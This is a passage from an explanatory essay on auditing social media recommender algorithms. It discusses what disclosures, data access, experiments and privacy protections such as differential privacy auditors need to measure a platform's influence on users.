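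The tests work best where a law prohibits something specific from affecting the feed. To check compliance with the DSA's rule on feeds without profiling, for example, an auditor could invent two users who follow the same accounts but have different viewing histories, and see whether their feeds differ.

The law offers no such comparison for TikTok's body-image videos. A regulator could cap their share of a teenager's feed at 10 per cent, and an auditor could easily test whether TikTok obeyed, but it would take a field experiment to show whether 10 per cent was low enough to protect anyone.

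## How much transparency does an audit of influence need?

How much a platform has to disclose depends on what the auditor wants to know. Transparency isn't always needed to detect influence, though many people regard it as "an indispensable precondition" for democratic control of platforms, as the legal scholar Leerssen notes in *Outside the Black Box*. Gauthier and colleagues detected an effect of X's algorithm on political opinions without the company's help, because X lets anyone switch feeds. But they couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the weight on replies, the posts from strangers or anything else inside the system.

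### A menu of disclosures

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, sort what platforms could disclose into documentation, data, code and research.

In its documentation, a platform can tell users why they saw a post and what it has inferred about them. It can also describe the whole system, including major ranking changes and any emergency "break-glass" measures in force. Readers of Meta's 2020 election studies lacked information about the emergency measures, which led to the dispute over the control group.

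Data for an audit should include how many people saw a post as well as how many reacted to it. It also has to be complete. Facebook once gave academics a large dataset of shared links that turned out to lack data from roughly half of its American users.

Stray and colleagues expected little from code alone, because what users see also depends on what other people post.

The research category covers a company's internal experiments and its joint studies with outsiders. The three authors thought outsiders should be able to design and run experiments on a platform, because many of the most pressing questions are about causes and data alone can't answer them. This access is the most valuable item on the menu for an audit of influence. Platforms have been slow to offer it, and Stray later helped run a large experiment without their cooperation by re-ranking feeds in the browser.

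### Seeing a system and understanding it

In *Seeing without knowing*, the best-known critique of transparency as an ideal, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people who can see inside a system do not necessarily understand it or have the power to govern it. For example, when Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the error arose. Code and training data also describe a system at one moment, while the system goes on learning. Publishing a company's faults may change nothing if the company has no reason to fear exposure.

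Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at how the software, the company and the users affect one another. The earlier example of fitness videos supports their approach. The ranking model was identical whether people's tastes came first or exposure created them, so an auditor would have to look beyond the model to tell which had happened.

Their argument shows that transparency isn't sufficient, but they accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. They also cite research on how children learn, which suggests that people come to understand complex systems by interacting with them. An auditor who changes the reply weight for a random group of users and watches what happens is learning about the system in much the same way.

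### Watching continuously

Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, object to occasional inspections because a platform's behaviour depends on its ranking, its users' habits and what people post, all of which keep changing. If a company changes its ranking for two weeks, and an auditor records feeds for one randomly chosen week a year, the auditor has about a one in 18 chance of recording even a day of the change.

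Rieder and Hofmann want lasting arrangements that let outsiders watch a platform as it runs. These include data agreements with researchers, public interfaces built for accountability, interfaces for software developers, and scraping, in which a program copies what appears on users' screens. They cite the example of German petrol stations, which must report their prices to the competition authority in real time so that websites and apps can publish them.

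Because every user gets a different feed, a public record of recommendations would have to consist mostly of totals. Leerssen (2020), in *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, suggests publishing the most recommended posts by day, country and age group, as well as the platform's decisions to demote particular posts. Journalists covering an election could use such data immediately, without having to be vetted first.

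Vetting can also be contentious. Facebook's fact-checking partners once included the Daily Caller, a website that critics accused of spreading disinformation. Public data avoids this problem and also lets citizens check on the regulator, which matters if governments press platforms to demote certain speech. Leerssen concedes that public records may not be enough to prove bias, but thinks they could show where to investigate.

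Continuous data is much better evidence of exposure than an annual snapshot, but it doesn't supply a comparison group, so it can't measure influence by itself.

### Are the outputs enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with deeper levels. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes everything in the model, including its learned parameters. The paper uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code, training data and the findings of internal evaluations.

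Access to a system's outputs alone is not enough for an audit. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can find faults but can't prove that there are none. Testers also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. And a company that knows the test cases can prepare for them.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data or a description of the training procedure can't replace it, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. Such information can still help auditors spot problems early. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. Its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. According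 to Cen and Alur, Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weight in 2017 could have asked about it then.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, how much of the audited model they could see and how many queries they could make.

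One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For the larger auditing networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. Another task was to detect whether a company had secretly returned the model's answer to a different question. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made, and improved only when they could see more of the model.

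Goyal and colleagues tested simple classifiers and language models, not recommenders, but their results suggest that auditors should ask for more outputs if they trust the ones they get, and need to inspect the system's internals if they suspect cheating.

Even white-box access is not enough to measure a recommender's influence on users. Of everything Casper and colleagues list, internal evaluations come closest to measuring it, provided they include experiments on users.

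### Matching questions to disclosures

Only the first question in the table needs nothing from the platform beyond a setting that it already offers.

| Audit question | Least disclosure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does switching between two available feeds change users' opinions? | None |
| What does the platform show a whole population, such as all 15-year-olds in Germany? | Exposure logs |
| Why did one post rank above another for a given user? | Production weights and rules, and the model's predictions for both posts |
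| Did a particular ranking change alter what people saw? | A dated change log, and exposure logs from before and after |
| How much influence does one mechanism have, such as the reply weight? | Results of an experiment that varied only that mechanism, or the power to assign users to one |
| Does an effect last for years? | Results from a long-running holdback group |
| Does the feed affect a small, vulnerable group? | Individual records from a very large experiment, or help in recruiting the group |
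| Has the company reported its experiments fairly? | A register of all its experiments, with their plans and results |

Researchers can ask randomly chosen people to change a feed setting and then survey them. This doesn't work if the platform offers only one feed. Browser extensions can create other feeds, but the ones described earlier did not work in phone apps.

Volunteers can record their own feeds, but they are rarely typical of the whole population of users. Counts of likes are only a rough substitute for records of views.

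To explain why a recommender ranked one post above another, an auditor needs the posts' scores. The weights alone don't give a score, because the system multiplies them by predictions about a particular user. X's September 2025 release included neither the weights' values nor the trained model that makes the predictions. An auditor doesn't need the model's parameters if the company will run the model on request and return its predictions.

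Without a dated log of ranking changes, researchers have to guess when a change happened, and may mistake the effect of an election for the effect of the change. Solarova and colleagues found that professional auditors had the same problem in TikTok's case. Even with a good log, researchers can't rule out other events that week as causes if the change reached every user at once, so the log should also record any group that got the change later, for comparison.

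Switching users to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single mechanism, such as the weight the ranking gives to replies. That requires an experiment that varies the weight and keeps the rest of the ranking the same. If the company has already run one, the results may be enough. Otherwise, someone has to assign users to different weights. Outsiders can do this on Bluesky, but only with feeds they have built themselves.

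Outside researchers could in principle follow people for years to measure influence, but participants leave. A study that loses 3 per cent of its participants a month has only a third of them left after three years. Users in a platform's holdback group don't have to do anything to stay in it, but the platform's logs record only their behaviour, so the platform also has to survey them about their beliefs and feelings.

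Suppose a feed worsens anxiety by 0.2 standard deviations (SD) in one user in 200 and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is then 0.001 SD. By the formula given earlier, detecting it would take about 31 million participants. If researchers know who belongs to the affected group, they need only about 790 of its members, though a random sample would have to contain about 158,000 people to include that many. A published average is therefore of little use to an auditor, who needs individual records that identify members of the group. This may require health data and the users' consent.

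The register has to list each experiment before anyone knows the result, to stop a company from releasing only its most flattering studies.

### Protecting privacy by adding noise

Exposure logs can reveal a person's politics, health or sexuality, and platforms have been careless with such data before. From 2010 to 2015, Facebook let app developers collect the profiles of users' friends without asking the friends. But auditors rarely need to know who anyone is, because they need accurate totals and comparisons, which a platform can often supply without handing over names.

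Removing names is weak protection, because someone may recognise a person from the rest of the record. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to published figures. It requires that, for every possible result:

P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A small ε means the published figures reveal very little about whether any one person's record was in the data. For a count, where one person can change the total by at most 1, a standard method adds or subtracts random noise with an average size of 1/ε.

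Suppose a platform tests a less repetitive feed on 100 teenagers who have had eating disorders. After a month, 22 of the 50 with the ordinary feed say they are skipping meals, compared with 10 of the 50 with the new one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

With ε = 0.1, the noise in each count averages 10, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 20. The published figures might easily be 9 and 21, which would make the safer feed look harmful. With ε = 1, the standard deviation falls to 2 and the difference is still clear. But a given result can then be up to 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it, compared with 1.1 times at ε = 0.1. If the test had 50,000 teenagers in each group and the same proportions, the counts would be 22,000 and 10,000, and either amount of noise would be negligible.

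The noise therefore distorts figures most for small groups, which are often the ones an auditor is most worried about. It also makes continuous observation harder, because each new figure about the same people weakens their privacy protection. To keep the total ε for a year at 1, the simplest method would add noise averaging 365 in size to each daily count. That hardly matters for a post with a million viewers, but for one with 200, the average noise would be larger than the count itself.

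In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records can greatly increase auditors' errors. They cite work by Imana and colleagues suggesting that differential privacy need not weaken an audit much if the auditor uses a larger sample and balances the groups. Auditors can seldom do that when they study a rare condition.

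A secure research environment avoids much of this problem, because researchers analyse the exact records and take away only results that the operator has checked. In the example, they could compare 22 with 10 inside the environment and report that the difference was statistically significant. Rieder and Hofmann suggest a version in which outsiders send limited programs to the platform's servers, so that the data never leaves. But far fewer people can repeat the analysis, so journalists and most academics would have to trust the researchers given access.

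### Secrecy, spam and empty disclosure

Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but it is nearly true for audits of influence. An auditor can learn more about influence from an experiment on the reply weight than from the code, and the result is less useful to a competitor. Where an auditor does need the code or the model, companies can use confidentiality agreements and on-site inspection, as other industries do. Casper and colleagues add that staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

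Preventing spam is a better reason for secrecy. If a platform published the exact words its spam filter looks for, spammers would stop using them. But this is a reason to keep certain details from the public, not from a regulator or an auditor. It also doesn't apply to everything a platform might publish. Leerssen sees no compelling reason to hide which posts a platform has demoted, since the platform has chosen to leave them up. Exposure totals and the results of old experiments should be of little use to spammers.

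The most serious drawback of disclosure may be that it can make a company look accountable when it isn't. Ananny and Crawford describe organisations that release so many records that nobody can find the important ones. Zaccour and colleagues warn that a company can hand over poor data, claim to be cooperating and keep its system's faults hidden. Leerssen notes that transparency rules have also served as a pretext for avoiding binding duties.

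These are good reasons to distrust disclosure for its own sake. The best reply is to tie each disclosure to a question, decide in advance what answer would count as a failure, and give someone the power to act on the result. For example, a single page of results from a well-designed experiment might show whether a platform's feed makes teenagers anxious, which publishing 600,000 lines of its code would not.

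### Who needs what?

*Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. Most users lack the time or data to be that audience. They need controls that work, truthful reasons for what they see, and a way to correct what the platform has inferred about them, whereas few would benefit from a list of ranking weights.

Journalists and campaigners need public totals that they can use quickly and without permission. Researchers who study influence need exposure logs, surveys and individual-level results from experiments, usually in a secure environment. They also need a way to propose new experiments.

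Auditors who check a company's compliance need to know which version of the system was running on which date, and they need to test it with inputs they choose. They don't need every user's history unless they are checking a claim about exposure or harm.

Regulators need the broadest access, because they may have to check whether the company gave everyone else accurate information. They should be able to see the register of experiments and inspect the production system without warning. Article 40 of the DSA covers only existing data. If a company has never tested whether its feed harms a particular group, a regulator would need the power to require an experiment, with independent ethical review and the participants' consent. The regulator would also need staff who can judge the experiment's design, and Leerssen warned in 2020 that public authorities were short of that expertise.
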